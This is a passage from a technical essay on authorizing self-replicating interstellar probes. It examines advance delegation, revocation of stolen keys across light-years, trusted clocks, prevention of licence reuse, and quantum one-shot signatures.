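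Britain delegates in advance. Since the early 1970s, according to Jersey Evening Post's *‘Grim briefings’ on nuclear option await Starmer on first day as PM*, each of its nuclear-armed submarines has carried a handwritten letter from the prime minister. The letter says what the captain should do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country and nobody is left to authorize a launch. The historian Peter Hennessy lists four typical options, and each has a counterpart for probes:

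- Retaliate. The probes continue copying.
- Do not retaliate. The probes stop.
- Join an allied navy. The probes accept licences from a successor that the origin has named.
- Use your own judgement. Each branching probe may decide for itself.

The government has refused to release information it holds about the prime minister's options, as Pashby (2026) reports in *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders options*. A probe's instructions for silence could not be kept secret in the same way, because every probe would carry them and anyone who captured one could read them.

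The captain also has to decide whether the silence is real. One reported test is whether the submarine can still pick up BBC Radio 4, according to Portal Obronny's *Nowy premier Zjednoczonego Królestwa i listy ostateczne*. In 1983, the procedure for the older Polaris submarines required either an evident nuclear attack on Britain or four hours without any British naval communications. A probe could wait much longer than four hours, but it would have less evidence. It could not tell a dead civilization from a broken receiver or an enemy's jammer.

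Advance delegation is riskier for probes than for submarines for two other reasons. Each new prime minister replaces the letters, whereas the origin might need thousands of years to replace a probe's instruction. And a submarine carries a fixed number of missiles, while an instruction to keep copying has no natural end. Unlocking unlimited copying after a long silence would also reward jamming, as failing open does.

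Any permission that takes effect through silence should therefore be small, such as the single replacement per probe suggested earlier. For anything larger, naming a successor looks like the best of the four options. The origin could certify seven stations in advance and let any four of them jointly license copying, but only after a probe had gone 1,000 years without a message signed by the root key. An attacker who jammed the origin's messages would then also need four station keys to license copying.

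The successors must not be the only stations that relay the origin's messages, because they could then take power by withholding those messages for 1,000 years. The origin should also broadcast directly to the probes, or use relays that would gain nothing by withholding its messages.

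## Revoking a stolen key across light-years

Suppose a thief copies the private key of a station 500 light-years from the origin. The station's certificate limits where the thief can license copying, but inside that region no probe can tell a forged licence from a genuine one. News of the theft takes 500 years to reach the origin, which keeps renewing the certificate until then. Somebody has to warn the probes, but the warning can't travel faster than the forged licences.

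### Lists, expiry dates and certificates of health

On the internet, an issuer can withdraw certificates by signing a list of their serial numbers, called a revocation list. Before trusting a certificate, a program checks whether its number is on the latest list. The standard format, reproduced on Docs.rs, a library of software documentation, requires an issue date and allows a date for the next update.

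If a list omits the optional date, the verifier needs no clock, but anyone who jams the probe's receiver can keep it relying on an old list forever. If the date is included, the verifier can reject the list once that date has passed, as some checking code on Docs.rs does. The probe then stops copying itself until a new list arrives, so the verifier needs a trusted clock as well as fresh messages.

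A program can also check directly with the issuer whether a certificate is still valid. *DTN Security Key Management* (Templin and Burleigh, 2015), a proposal for networks with long delays, describes traditional methods as infeasible because a round trip may take longer than the period in which two machines can communicate.

A probe with a clock can tell that its licence has expired without receiving a message. In 2026 Let's Encrypt, a free issuer of web certificates, made 160-hour certificates generally available. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) calls revocation "an unreliable system" that can leave people exposed to a stolen key for up to 90 days.

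*No Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates* (Housley, Okubo and Mandel, 2024) describes a certificate as short-lived if it expires before anyone could detect the theft of its key, report it and distribute a revocation, which makes revoking it pointless. By that standard, a 1,000-year certificate is short-lived for a station 500 light-years from the origin, because the report would take at least 500 years to reach the origin and the revocation at least another 500 to come back.

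In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest proposes replacing revocation lists with positive evidence. A bureau issues a "certificate of health" stating that it has received no evidence that a key is lost or stolen. Whoever relies on the signature decides how recent the certificate must be, since they bear the risk. But a probe 1,000 light-years from the bureau receives certificates that are at least 1,000 years old, so a verifier that required anything newer would never allow copying.

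Rivest also suggests giving a certificate a period in which it is definitely good and a later period in which it is probably good. A verifier could allow all the licensed copies in the first period but only one replacement probe in the second.

| Method | Fresh messages | Trusted clock | Effect of jamming the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list with no update date | Needed | Not needed | The probe keeps accepting the stolen key |
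| Revocation list with an update date | Needed | Needed | Copying stops when the list is out of date |
| Expiry date | Needed only for renewal | Needed | Copying stops when the certificate expires |
| Certificate of health | Needed | Needed | Copying stops when the newest one is too old |

### Knowing what year it is

Three of these four methods fail if the probe has the wrong date. The mission must define its calendar because a moving clock runs slow compared with one at home. The simplest choice is to count years at the origin and have each probe correct its own clock. During 10,000 origin years of flight, a probe's clock advances 9,950 years at 10% of the speed of light, 8,660 years at 50% and 1,411 years at 99% (calculated from special relativity). Without the correction, the probe would accept certificates long after they expired.

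The correction is easy at low speeds but much harder at 99% of the speed of light, where an error of 0.1% of light speed in the probe's recorded velocity shifts the date by about 500 years over the same flight.

During long dormancy, a stopped clock is a bigger problem than clock drift. A clock that is wrong by one part in a million drifts by less than four days in 10,000 years. But if the power fails and the clock stops, the probe may restart with no record of whether it was off for a week or a millennium. A sealed radioactive sample could help measure the missing time. Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years, so measuring the remaining fraction to within 0.1% of its value would give the elapsed time to within about eight years. The probe could also estimate the date from the positions of nearby stars, which move relative to one another.

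Each child probe also needs a starting date for its clock. If it copies the date from its parent, a 300-year error in the parent's clock will pass to all its descendants, so the child should check the date against the stars before it accepts any licence.

Signed messages can correct a clock that is behind, but not one that is ahead. If a probe 300 light-years from the origin receives a genuine message dated year 5,000, the year must be at least 5,300. It could be much later, because an attacker might have recorded the message and replayed it. The verifier should therefore let signed dates move its clock forward but never back. Otherwise a replayed message could make expired certificates appear valid again.

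Someone who stole a key for signing dates could still set the clock far into the future and make every licence expire. To prevent this, the verifier could reject any date far from the one indicated by its radioactive sample and the stars.

The date format also needs attention. Housley and colleagues explain that internet certificates with no planned expiry carry the last second of the year 9999 as their end date. A probe launched today with such a certificate would reach that date in less than 8,000 years.

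### The head start of a forged licence

Suppose a thief steals the key and immediately broadcasts a forged licence. The station discovers the theft D years later and broadcasts a revocation from the same place. Both signals travel at the speed of light, so the revocation reaches each probe D years after the forged licence, however far away the probe is.

If only the origin can revoke, the delay is longer. The station has to report the theft over a distance of r light-years, and the revocation then has to travel p light-years from the origin to the probe. The probe is exposed for

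D + r + p − s years.

For a probe beyond the thief on the same line from the origin, p equals r + s, and the exposure is D + 2r. A theft 500 light-years out therefore gives 1,000 years plus D. The table uses that theft and assumes that the station discovers it after ten years. (All the derivations of exposure and catch-up times in this section are arithmetic, and assume that every message travels at the speed of light without stopping.)

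| Position of the probe | Forged licence arrives | Revocation arrives | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light-years beyond the thief | Year 100 | Year 1,110 | 1,010 years |
| 500 light-years from the origin, at right angles to the thief | Year 707 | Year 1,010 | 303 years |
| 500 light-years from the origin, on the far side from the thief | Year 1,000 | Year 1,010 | 10 years |

Moving the power to revoke elsewhere can shorten the exposure to a minimum of D, because the route from the thief to the revoker and then to the probe is never shorter than the straight line from the thief to the probe.

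The same formula gives how long the thief can keep sending licences that this probe will accept. Smailes and colleagues measured something similar in their interplanetary simulation, but they counted from when an authority issued the revocation. With ordinary revocation lists and an authority in each part of the network, the average was −104.5 seconds, meaning that the attacker typically had to send a message before the revocation was issued for anyone to accept it. The worst case was about 24 minutes, mainly because of the light delay between planets. Even when the average is negative, messages sent early enough still get through, and a probe may need only one licence to replicate.

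The simulation also included a method in which the sender obtains proof that its key is still good and attaches the proof to the message. Rivest had recommended that the signer supply such evidence, largely for economy. This method raised the average to 1,366 seconds because the revocation had less time to spread before the check. A thief could obtain the proof before the revocation and keep using it afterwards, so a probe should check with a nearby authority if it can.

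How much damage an exposure allows depends on how fast the probes build. In 1,010 years, probes that needed 425 years for construction and 100 for each flight would not finish a second generation. Probes that could build in ten years would finish nine, and if each built two children per generation, one probe would become 19,683. (This assumes that the forged licences cover all the descendants and that none fails.)

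Slow construction also gives the revocation time to arrive. If the verifier checks again for revocations before activating a child, an exposure shorter than the 425-year build produces no working offspring. With D no more than 25 years, this second check protects against every theft within 200 light-years of the origin, even if only the origin can revoke. The probe would still have mined the ore and built most of an unlicensed machine.

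### Catching an expanding frontier

The origin may also need to stop every probe, for example after discovering that someone stole a key years before launch. The revocation then has to reach the outermost probes, which are moving away.

Suppose that the frontier leaves the origin in year 0 at a speed of βc, where c is the speed of light, and the revocation leaves in year t₀. After t years, the frontier is βt light-years away and the revocation has covered t − t₀. Setting these equal gives a catch-up time, counted from launch, of

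t = t₀/(1 − β).

For a revocation that leaves 1,000 years after launch, the results are:

| Average speed of the frontier | Catch-up time after launch | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 1,111 years | 111 light-years |
| β = 0.5 | 2,000 years | 1,000 light-years |
| β = 0.99 | 100,000 years | 99,000 light-years |

If the probes travel at 99% of the speed of light (β = 0.99), the revocation is effectively useless within the Galaxy, because the first probes would reach a star 50,000 light-years away about 495 years before it does.

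But β is the average speed including stops, and probes must stop often to build copies. With hops of 10 light-years and 425 years of construction at each star, the frontier would advance at only about 0.023c even if the probes flew at almost the speed of light. A revocation sent in year 1,000 would catch it about 24 years later. Barlow's slower frontier advances at 0.009c, so the delay would be about nine years. For slow builders, the long exposure after a distant theft is a much bigger problem than a frontier that outruns the revocation.

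### Waiting before a licence takes effect

A verifier can allow for a late revocation by waiting before it acts on a licence. Some designs for storing Bitcoin, a digital currency spent by signing messages, use the same idea. In the vault described in *Bitcoin covenants unchained* (2020), a withdrawal takes effect only after a fixed time, and until then the owner can cancel it with a separate recovery key. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes a similar vault, in which the money can move to a set address after a delay or to a recovery address immediately. A probe could likewise wait before acting on a licence but act on a revocation immediately.

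A thief might steal the recovery key too. *Bitcoin covenants unchained* therefore proposes a vault in which the recovery key can only put the money back under lock. Even with both keys, the thief can't take the money as long as the owner keeps cancelling the withdrawals. The weakness of such a scheme for a probe is that a thief with the recovery key could keep cancelling genuine licences.

*Architecture for Delay-Tolerant Key Administration* (Burleigh, Horres and colleagues, 2018), a proposal for space networks, also schedules keys in advance. Each new key has an "effective time", and notice of the key must reach every receiver before then. The proposal was a draft standard from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Boeing, and has since expired. It assumes that clocks would drift by only a few seconds without outside correction.

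A probe can't rely on an effective time that the signer chooses, because a thief with the signer's key could backdate it. The probe should count the waiting period from when it receives the licence, which requires only a reliable timer.

The delay depends on who can revoke. If only the origin can, a probe near a station r light-years from home has to wait D + 2r years to be safe, where D is the maximum time stations take to discover a theft. That is D years longer than asking the origin for a licence, so delegation saves no time. If a revoker is always within 100 light-years of the thief and stations discover thefts within ten years, the wait falls to 210 years. For probes that travel at a tenth of the speed of light in 10-light-year hops, waiting that long at each hop would lengthen a 1,000-light-year journey from 10,000 years to 31,000, ignoring construction. The same wait would add less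 than 2% to Barlow's 11,000-year cycle.

Part of the wait can overlap with other work. If the station issues a child's licence when the child departs, a 100-year flight covers 100 years of the wait, but the station has to decide on the licence before the child has observed its destination. The wait can also run during construction, if the origin accepts the risk of partly built machines.

Waiting does not help if a thief jams the revocation notice. Burleigh and colleagues number their notices, which they call bulletins, so that a receiver can spot a gap and request the missing one. But if a jammer blocks every bulletin, no later one arrives to reveal the gap. The verifier should therefore require an unbroken series of bulletins up to the end of the waiting period and continue to block copying if the bulletins stop.

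### Giving nearby stations the power to revoke

*Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (Yasmin, Esteves-Verissimo and Shoker, 2026) reports that no dedicated service for issuing or checking certificates operates in space. A satellite doesn't have room for complete revocation lists, so it may have to forward a certificate to the ground for checking or wait until it next passes a ground station. The paper proposes moving the checking service into orbit, and in one version the issuing service as well.

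For probes, storage is a smaller problem than distance. If seven station keys leak per century across the whole Galaxy, as assumed earlier, there would be about 700 revocations in 10,000 years. Storing a 32-byte hash of each revoked key would take only about 22 kilobytes, plus signatures.

Distance is a reason to let neighbouring stations revoke each other's keys. If a station q light-years from the thief can do this, the longest exposure falls from D + 2r to D + 2q. If the theft happens 500 light-years from home and the revoking station is 50 light-years from the thief, the longest exposure is D plus 100 years instead of D plus 1,000 years. Local revocation does not delay genuine licences, but it gives many more people the power to stop probes from copying themselves.

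To limit that power, the verifier could require several stations to agree. In an example from Burleigh and colleagues, eight authorities each transmit parts of a bulletin, and a receiver needs parts from at least five to read it, so no authority can revoke a key alone or block a revocation by staying silent. But the authorities must first agree on the bulletin's contents over links with less than a second of delay, which stations light-years apart can't do. Instead, each station could sign its own revocation, and the probe could count them. The exposure would then depend on the last station needed to reach the required number.

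Relays can also help by discarding messages signed with revoked keys. Smailes and colleagues tested this kind of "relay firewall" on messages travelling between planets. When jamming destroyed half the messages on those links, a revocation took an average of 2,670 seconds to protect everyone with ordinary revocation lists, and about 690 seconds with the firewall and improved checking methods. Between stars, a firewall would stop forged licences only if they passed through a relay, and a thief with a strong enough transmitter could avoid the relays.

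### Letting permission lapse

A certificate's expiry date takes effect even if a thief jams the revocation. If the station 500 light-years from home licenses probes up to 100 light-years away and receives a new certificate every 100 years, each certificate has to last 700 years: 500 for delivery, 100 until the next one arrives and 100 for a licence to reach a probe.

News of a theft reaches the origin in year D + 500. A certificate signed there just before then remains valid until year D + 1,200. A revocation would reach the station's probes between years D + 900 and D + 1,100, so letting permission lapse takes 100 to 300 years longer than revoking it. Renewals already in transit help the thief, because each one certifies the stolen key again.

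Renewal by a neighbour would be much faster. If a station 50 light-years away issued a new certificate every century, each would need to last only 250 years, and the stolen key would expire no later than year D + 300. But the neighbour would become a possible point of failure for the region.

Renewal adds no travel delay when everything works. But if each certificate expires just as its renewal is due, one missed renewal can stop copying for a century, even though nobody has stolen a key. A certificate that lasted another 100 years would survive one missed message, but it would also give a thief another 100 years to use a stolen key. The origin should probably use both revocation, which is faster, and expiry, which still works if revocation messages are jammed.

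### False revocations

Each of these remedies makes copying easier to stop, including for attackers. An attacker can do this by stealing or misusing enough revocation keys, without breaking the signature algorithm.

A false order could affect more than the probes that receive it. On the figures used earlier, the population shrinks if fewer than 62.5% of copying attempts go ahead. If 90% normally do, an attacker could make the whole population shrink by permanently blocking just under a third of those.

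A revocation may be impossible to undo. *Revocation* (2020), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, points out that a verifier may reasonably treat a revocation as permanent and delete the certificate. The issuer then cannot make the verifier trust that certificate again. If the revoked key is the root key, no higher authority can certify a replacement.

Rivest asks who should be allowed to declare a key stolen, and on what basis. His standard method is a "suicide note", a statement signed with the key itself, saying that nobody should trust the key any more. A station could write one in advance and leave copies with its neighbours, in case a thief destroyed its equipment. A thief who signed one would only end their own ability to use the key. This protects a station's key well against false revocations by outsiders, although a neighbour could release its copy without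 cause.

The root key needs different treatment, since a thief could use it to sign a suicide note and end copying everywhere. The successors that the origin names before launch could take over when probes receive such a note, as well as after a long silence. Probes would then accept licences signed by any four of the seven successor stations. The origin could also retire a stolen root key this way, as long as the thief had not stolen four successor keys too.

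For ordinary stations, one option is a temporary suspension that ends unless the origin confirms it. At 500 light-years, the suspension would have to last at least 1,000 years, and a thief who jammed the confirmation could then use the stolen key again. Reserve keys look better. The origin could certify several public keys for each station in advance, and the station could keep the private keys at separate sites. A permanent revocation would then disable only one of the station's keys, and copying in its region could continue.

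An attacker with enough revocation votes could still cancel the reserve keys one after another. The probes could slow this attack by accepting at most one revocation per station every 100 years, but a thief who stole two of a station's keys could then keep using the second for another century.

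## Stopping a licence from being used twice without a shared record

Revocation and expiry deal with stolen keys, but a probe can also use a genuine licence more than once. Suppose the origin sends Probe 7 a licence to start building one child between mission years 400 and 500. A parent normally gives its child a new identity, but a fault makes Probe 7 copy its whole memory into the child, as that memory stood before the verifier marked the licence as used. The child is now a second Probe 7 with an unused licence.

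If each machine builds one copy every ten years and every copy repeats the mistake, ten doublings turn one machine into 2^10 = 1,024 by year 500. This calculation assumes that nothing breaks and the ore lasts. All of the machines hold a licence with a genuine signature, and there is no stolen key to revoke. The expiry date stops the growth then. It would have stopped a slow builder much sooner, because a copy that takes 425 years to build would start up with an expired licence.

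### Why data alone cannot mark a second use

The difficulty follows from three premises:

1. A licence is a string of bits, and so is the content of a probe's memory. A machine that can copy its own blueprint can copy both exactly.
2. A verifier's answer depends on its own state and on the data it receives. Two identical verifiers in identical states, given identical data, return the same answer.
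3. Verifiers at different stars can't consult each other in time. At a distance of 10 light-years, a question and its answer take 20 years.

So if one verifier accepts the licence, an identical verifier at another star will accept a copy. Adding a "single use" field doesn't help, because the copy has the same field. *One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication* (Amos, Georgiou and colleagues, 2020) describes the same obstacle for someone who wants a deputy to sign only one message on their behalf, because whatever information lets the deputy sign once also lets them sign again.

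Making acceptance random, to get around the second premise, would not reliably limit a licence to one use. If two duplicate verifiers each toss a coin, they accept the licence once on average, but a quarter of the time both accept it and a quarter of the time neither does. The odds of acceptance would also have to match the number of duplicates, which nobody knows. With 1,000 copies in circulation, the same coin toss would let about 500 through.

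That leaves three ways to prevent reuse: make the verifiers' states differ, make the places differ, or make a licence that nobody can copy.

### Counters, and a builder that can duplicate them

A verifier that records each licence it accepts can reject that licence the next time. This protection fails if the verifier's memory is rolled back, meaning restored to an older version. This can happen even without an intruder, because a probe that repairs damaged memory from a backup loses its record of every licence used since that backup and will accept those licences again.

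The usage record therefore needs different treatment from the rest of the probe's data. The verifier could keep several counters that only go up, and use the highest count. A faulty counter might then make the probe lose a licence, but it couldn't grant an extra one unless all the others failed too.

Physical counters resist rollback better. A chip can burn out a microscopic fuse for each use, and restoring a file doesn't repair the fuse. Ellery's generation counter has the same advantage because it also makes a physical change.

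On Earth, such counters are trustworthy largely because a chip's owner can't manufacture an identical one. A probe carries a factory and a blueprint that includes the verifier, so it could make a second verifier with the same identity and all its fuses intact.

Some chips take their identity from random manufacturing flaws, which even the manufacturer can't reproduce on purpose. If a licence named one verifier's pattern of flaws, a newly built verifier wouldn't match. But the pattern doesn't exist until the parent has built the chip, so the origin can't name it until a report arrives. A dishonest builder could also measure the pattern and make a chip that plays it back. Counters and hardware identities therefore protect well against accidents, but much less well against someone who controls the constructor.

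### Licences for one place

Even probes with identical hardware and memories can't be in the same place, so a licence can be tied to a location. If the licence names one star and the verifier uses the probe's own observations to check that it is there, a copy of the licence can't be used at any other star.

This confines reuse to a single planetary system, where the verifiers can share a record. Light takes only about 14 hours to cross 100 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Before enabling construction, a verifier could announce the licence by radio and listen for a month, in case another machine had already used it. Two exact duplicates might announce at the same moment and both withdraw, but their orbits differ, so a simple rule, such as giving priority to the one closer to the star, would break the tie. The check assumes that the duplicates still have working verifiers,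 since it would fail if a machine used the licence and kept silent.

A signer who knows the system well could go further and name a single asteroid. Restoring an old memory wouldn't replace the ore already mined from it. Two of Freitas's probes weigh 214,000 tons before fuel, and a rock of that mass with twice the density of water is only about 60 metres across. A real asteroid would have to be bigger, because much of it would be waste. The verifier would still have to recognize the right asteroid, so false navigation data could defeat this limit, as it could any limit based on place.

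The main drawback is that if the star has no usable ore, the probe can't use its licence at the next one. The origin could send a licence for each star, but then the probe could use both.

### Catching reuse afterwards

Digital money has the same problem, since a coin made of data is as easy to copy as a licence. A shop can phone the bank before accepting each coin, but that relies on a shared record, which distant probes lack. Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1990), in *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, removed the need for the call. Their system identifies a customer who spends a coin twice, but only after she has done so. Finney explains in *Detecting Double Spending* that a customer who spends each coin only once stays anonymous.

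The coin contains many pairs of sealed numbers. In each pair, one number is random and the other combines it with the customer's identity. If her identity is 0111 in binary and the random number is 1010, the combination is 1101, which has a 1 wherever the two differ. When she pays, the shop picks one number from each pair and she has to open it. Either number alone looks random. If she spends the coin again and another shop picks the other number from this pair, the bank can compare 1010 with 1101 in the same way and recover her identity, 0111.

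With 20 pairs, two shops choosing at random would make identical picks about one time in a million. To check that the customer built the coin honestly, the bank has her prepare twice as many pairs as it needs, opens a random half, and signs the rest.

A customer could still conspire with the second shop, which would send the bank an exact copy of the first shop's record. The bank would know that one of the shops was lying, but not which. Chaum and colleagues suggest giving each shop a fixed pattern of picks that differs in many places from every other shop's. A shop then makes the same picks every time, so it also has to keep its own list of the coins it has accepted.

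A similar arrangement would suit probes, with a fixed pattern for each star and a local list in each planetary system. But probes don't need anonymity, so they could use a simpler method in which each probe signs a receipt naming the licence, the child and the star. Two conflicting receipts would prove that the licence had been reused.

#### Signatures that expose the signer

Some schemes go further and reveal the private key of anyone who signs two conflicting messages. In 2014, Bertram Poettering and Douglas Stebila introduced one family of these schemes, which they called "double-authentication-preventing signatures".

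In a toy version, the probe's private key is 7, and the licence number determines a second secret, 3. The signature on a receipt with hash h is the remainder when 7h + 3 is divided by 11. A receipt with hash 2 gives 17, so its signature is 6. A conflicting receipt for the same licence, with hash 5, gives 38, so its signature is 5.

The two receipts are points on a line whose slope is the private key. From one to the other, the hash rises by 3 and the signature by 10 (counting in elevens). The only slope that fits is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves 10. One receipt alone doesn't reveal the slope. (The toy leaves out the public values that let others check a receipt.)

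Exposing a probe's key as a penalty gives the probe's powers to whoever finds the conflicting receipts, so the key should sign only receipts, never licences. With that restriction, exposure is useful because anyone who sees both receipts can work out the key and use it to sign a "suicide note" of the kind Rivest proposed, to tell verifiers to stop accepting that probe. No revocation authority has to act, and a probe that never signs conflicting receipts doesn't expose its key this way.

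#### Punishment after 200 years

Suppose two duplicates use one licence at stars 200 light-years apart. Their receipts can't meet until 100 years later, at the midpoint, and a warning takes another 100 years to travel back.

A bank's customer has an account, a legal identity and assets she could lose. Chaum and colleagues also describe a version in which spending one coin twice lets the bank blacklist all the other coins the customer withdrew with it. The threat of such penalties might deter a person considering reprogramming a probe. It has no effect on a faulty machine, which may have worn out by the time the warning arrives, leaving descendants with the same fault. Refusing to license those descendants makes sense as a way to contain the fault, though hardly as a punishment.

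Even a quarantine can fail, because a probe that keeps reusing one licence doesn't need any others. Withholding future licences matters only if the old one expires or applies to just one place. Given those limits, the origin or a nearby station could issue licences in instalments, sending each one only after conflicting receipts had had time to arrive.

### Quantum tokens

Anyone can copy a licence stored as ordinary data, but no machine can copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem). In *Quantum Tokens for Digital Signatures*, Ben-David and Sattath (2016) used this to design a token that lets its holder sign only one message on the issuer's behalf, because signing destroys the token.

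A four-qubit toy shows how a token can sign a single bit:

1. The issuer secretly chooses the set 0000, 0011, 0101 and 0110, and prepares the qubits in an equal superposition of all four strings. These qubits are the token.
2. To sign a 0, the holder measures the token and gets one string from that set, say 0101.
3. To sign a 1, the holder first applies a standard quantum operation that turns the token into a superposition of a partner set: 0000, 0111, 1000 and 1111. (Every string in one set shares an even number of 1s with every string in the other.) Measuring then gives, say, 0111.
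4. Anyone can check the result with a public program that tests whether a string belongs to the right set. The program doesn't reveal the sets themselves.

The string 0000 is in both sets, so it doesn't count as a signature, but with hundreds of qubits the all-zero string almost never comes up. The measurement leaves only one string, so the holder can't then get one from the other set. A longer message needs a token for each bit of its hash. If each token took 256 qubits, signing a 256-bit hash would use 65,536 qubits.

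With such a token, the origin could leave the choice of star open, so a probe that reached a barren system could still use its licence elsewhere. Probe 7 would sign "child 7-1, at this star" when it found good ore, and could never sign for child 7-1 at a different star.

The signed message is still ordinary data that can be copied. Ben-David and Sattath point out that a bank would need a database shared by its branches, because a customer could present copies of one signed document at several of them. A verifier can avoid needing a shared database by picking a fresh random number and requiring the probe to include it in the message that the token signs. A duplicate verifier will pick a different number, so it will reject the old signature. Random numbers didn't help with ordinary licences, but they work here because the token can sign only once. The number must come from a physical source,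 since duplicates running the same random-number software from the same state would pick the same one. The verifier must also discard the number after use and never restore it from a backup.

Delivery is a bigger obstacle, because the issuer has to send the quantum state itself. If the origin and the probe both had 10-metre telescopes and used infrared light, only about one photon in 10^18 would arrive over 10 light-years (calculated from the spread of the beam alone). An ordinary message can survive this loss because the sender can use any number of photons for each bit, but the sender can't do that with a token. Error correction can't restore a token when more than half of it is lost, because if a receiver could rebuild it from less than half, someone who collected the rest could rebuild a second copy. Quantum teleportation avoids this limit, but both ends then have to store quantum states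 while messages travel between them.

### One-shot signatures

Amos and colleagues found a way to avoid sending quantum states altogether, by having the receiver make the quantum key. They call the result a one-shot signature. Someone with one of Lamport's one-time keys can sign twice but shouldn't, whereas someone with a one-shot key can't. For a probe, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The probe prepares a superposition of all the possible inputs to a special public hash function, which maps many inputs to each output.
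2. It computes the hash of all these inputs at once and measures only the output, y. What remains is a superposition of just those inputs whose hash is y. This state is the private key, and y is the public key.
3. The probe sends y to the origin by ordinary radio. The origin writes y into a licence, signs the licence with its root key in the usual way, and sends it back.
4. To sign a 0, the probe steers the state towards inputs that begin with 0 and measures it. The input it gets is the signature. To sign a 1, it does the same with inputs that begin with 1.
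5. The verifier checks that the input has the hash y and begins with the right bit, and that the origin has signed y.

As with tokens, a longer message needs a separate state for each bit.

To sign both a 0 and a 1, the probe would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which the function is supposed to make infeasible. The probe can't make a spare key for the same reason, even though it controls the whole process. If it had two copies of the state, measuring both would very likely give it two such inputs. If it starts again from step 1, it gets a different y, which the origin hasn't signed.

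The origin needs only an ordinary computer and a radio, because the state that nobody can copy never leaves the probe. A thief who records the licence in transit gets a signature on y but not the matching state. The probe must send the first message, because if the origin's message were enough by itself, two probes could each copy it and make a working key. The exchange therefore takes as long as any other request to the origin.

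Semi-quantum tokens are a related option. Shmueli's *Semi-Quantum Tokenized Signatures* describes a scheme in which a sender with no quantum equipment can have even a dishonest receiver generate the token. *A Note on Publicly Verifiable Quantum Money with Low Quantum Computational Resources* (2025) points out that quantum tokens, unlike one-shot signatures, don't prevent the issuer from making more. This isn't a drawback for licences, because the origin has to be able to issue more.

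#### A copying limit that distant branches can't exceed

One-shot keys can also enforce a total across probes that never communicate. In Amos and colleagues' budget signatures, each public key comes with a number. The holder can divide that number between two new public keys by signing both together, which destroys the old private key.

Suppose the origin gives Probe 7 a budget of eight copies. Probe 7 splits it into 1 and 7 and spends the 1 on building a child. The child makes its own quantum key, and Probe 7 splits the remaining 7, giving the child 3 and keeping 4. To check a later licence, a verifier follows the chain of signatures back to the origin and confirms that no split adds up to more than the budget it came from. Even if both branches turn dishonest and lose contact, they can't build more than eight copies between them, which ordinary certificates can't guarantee.

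A similar chain protects against rollback. Amos and colleagues' "ordered signatures" carry numbers that can only increase, and each signature transfers signing authority to a new key and destroys the old one. A probe that restores last year's memory gets back its old records, but not the quantum key it has since used up. Messages get longer because each signature includes the whole chain before it.

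#### What the proof assumes

No-cloning is a law of physics, but one-shot signatures also depend on the mathematical assumption that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Anyone who could would be able to sign twice. Finding a suitable hash function is also difficult, because with the usual kind the superposition is probably no more useful than a single input, so the probe couldn't choose which bit to sign.

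Amos and colleagues proposed a suitable function in 2020 and proved it secure in an idealized model, but the proof had a fatal bug. Nobody had broken the scheme, but for several years it was unclear whether one-shot signatures could exist. In *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations*, Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) gave a new construction and the first proof based on widely studied assumptions. These include the hardness of a lattice problem called learning with errors and the existence of secure indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

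These assumptions are much stronger than the ones hash-based signatures need, and Shmueli and Zhandry leave open whether one-shot signatures are possible without obfuscation. Whoever sets up the scrambled function may also have a secret trapdoor, which Amos and colleagues say the person who set it up should destroy after publishing the function. For probes, the trapdoor would be another secret to protect before launch, and a thief with a copy might be able to make licences reusable.

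### Keeping a quantum key for 20 years

A probe 10 light-years from the origin must preserve its quantum key for at least 20 years while it waits for the signed licence. The longest storage times reported by late 2026 are measured in hours.

Pi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond-Ten-Hour Coherence in a Decoherence-Free Trapped-Ion Clock Qubit*, stored one qubit in a pair of ytterbium ions so that magnetic noise affecting both ions equally would cancel. They report a coherence time of roughly 10.5 hours, which is how long the quantum signal takes to decay to about 37% of its initial value. The previous record for ions was 90 minutes. However, they extrapolated the 10.5 hours from only 1,600 seconds of data, during which the signal fell by about 4%, and the estimate has an uncertainty of about three hours.

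Storage times in crystals depend heavily on what is stored. The review *Long-lived quantum memories with rare-earth ions doped in crystals* (Sa, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spins of europium ions have stayed coherent for about six hours. Researchers have retrieved a pulse of light from the same kind of crystal after one hour. For light as faint as a single photon, the record is only on the scale of minutes, because keeping the spins coherent for hours can take thousands of control pulses, and the noise from those pulses easily drowns out a single photon.

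Larger registers are even harder to keep coherent. *A Cavity-Interfaced Register of Trapped-Ion Qubits with Multi-Second Coherence* (2026) gives a coherence time of about 43 seconds for five ions in one trap, extrapolated from storage times of up to two seconds. A one-shot key would need thousands of qubits, which Amos and colleagues note must be highly entangled.

Twenty years is about 17,000 times the coherence time that Pi and colleagues report for a single qubit, but their ions are far from the physical limit. If spontaneous emission were the only source of decay, the state would last for millions of years. The team thinks months may be achievable with better cooling and shielding.

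Quantum error correction could also preserve a state for much longer than any of its physical qubits would last, by detecting and repairing errors as they occur. Keeping 65,536 corrected qubits intact for 20 years, at a million rounds of correction a second, would require less than one uncorrected error in 4 × 10^19 opportunities, counting each qubit in each round as one opportunity. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) lists a large error-corrected quantum computer among the requirements for making one-shot signatures practical, so the probe would need one anyway. A civilization that can build self-replicating probes might manage this, but place-bound licences with local lists would prevent most reuse and need only ordinary memory.

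A quantum key also can't be backed up, because it can't be copied, and better hardware won't change that. A single power failure could destroy the licence. The probe would then have to ask for a replacement, and the origin couldn't tell whether it had lost the key or was hiding it to get a second licence. Signing a meaningless message with a working key destroys the key and proves that it is gone, but a probe that has lost its key can't offer this proof. The safest policy would be to treat every missing key as unspent and send no replacement until the original licence had expired.

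## Radiation, hardware faults and wrongly accepted licences

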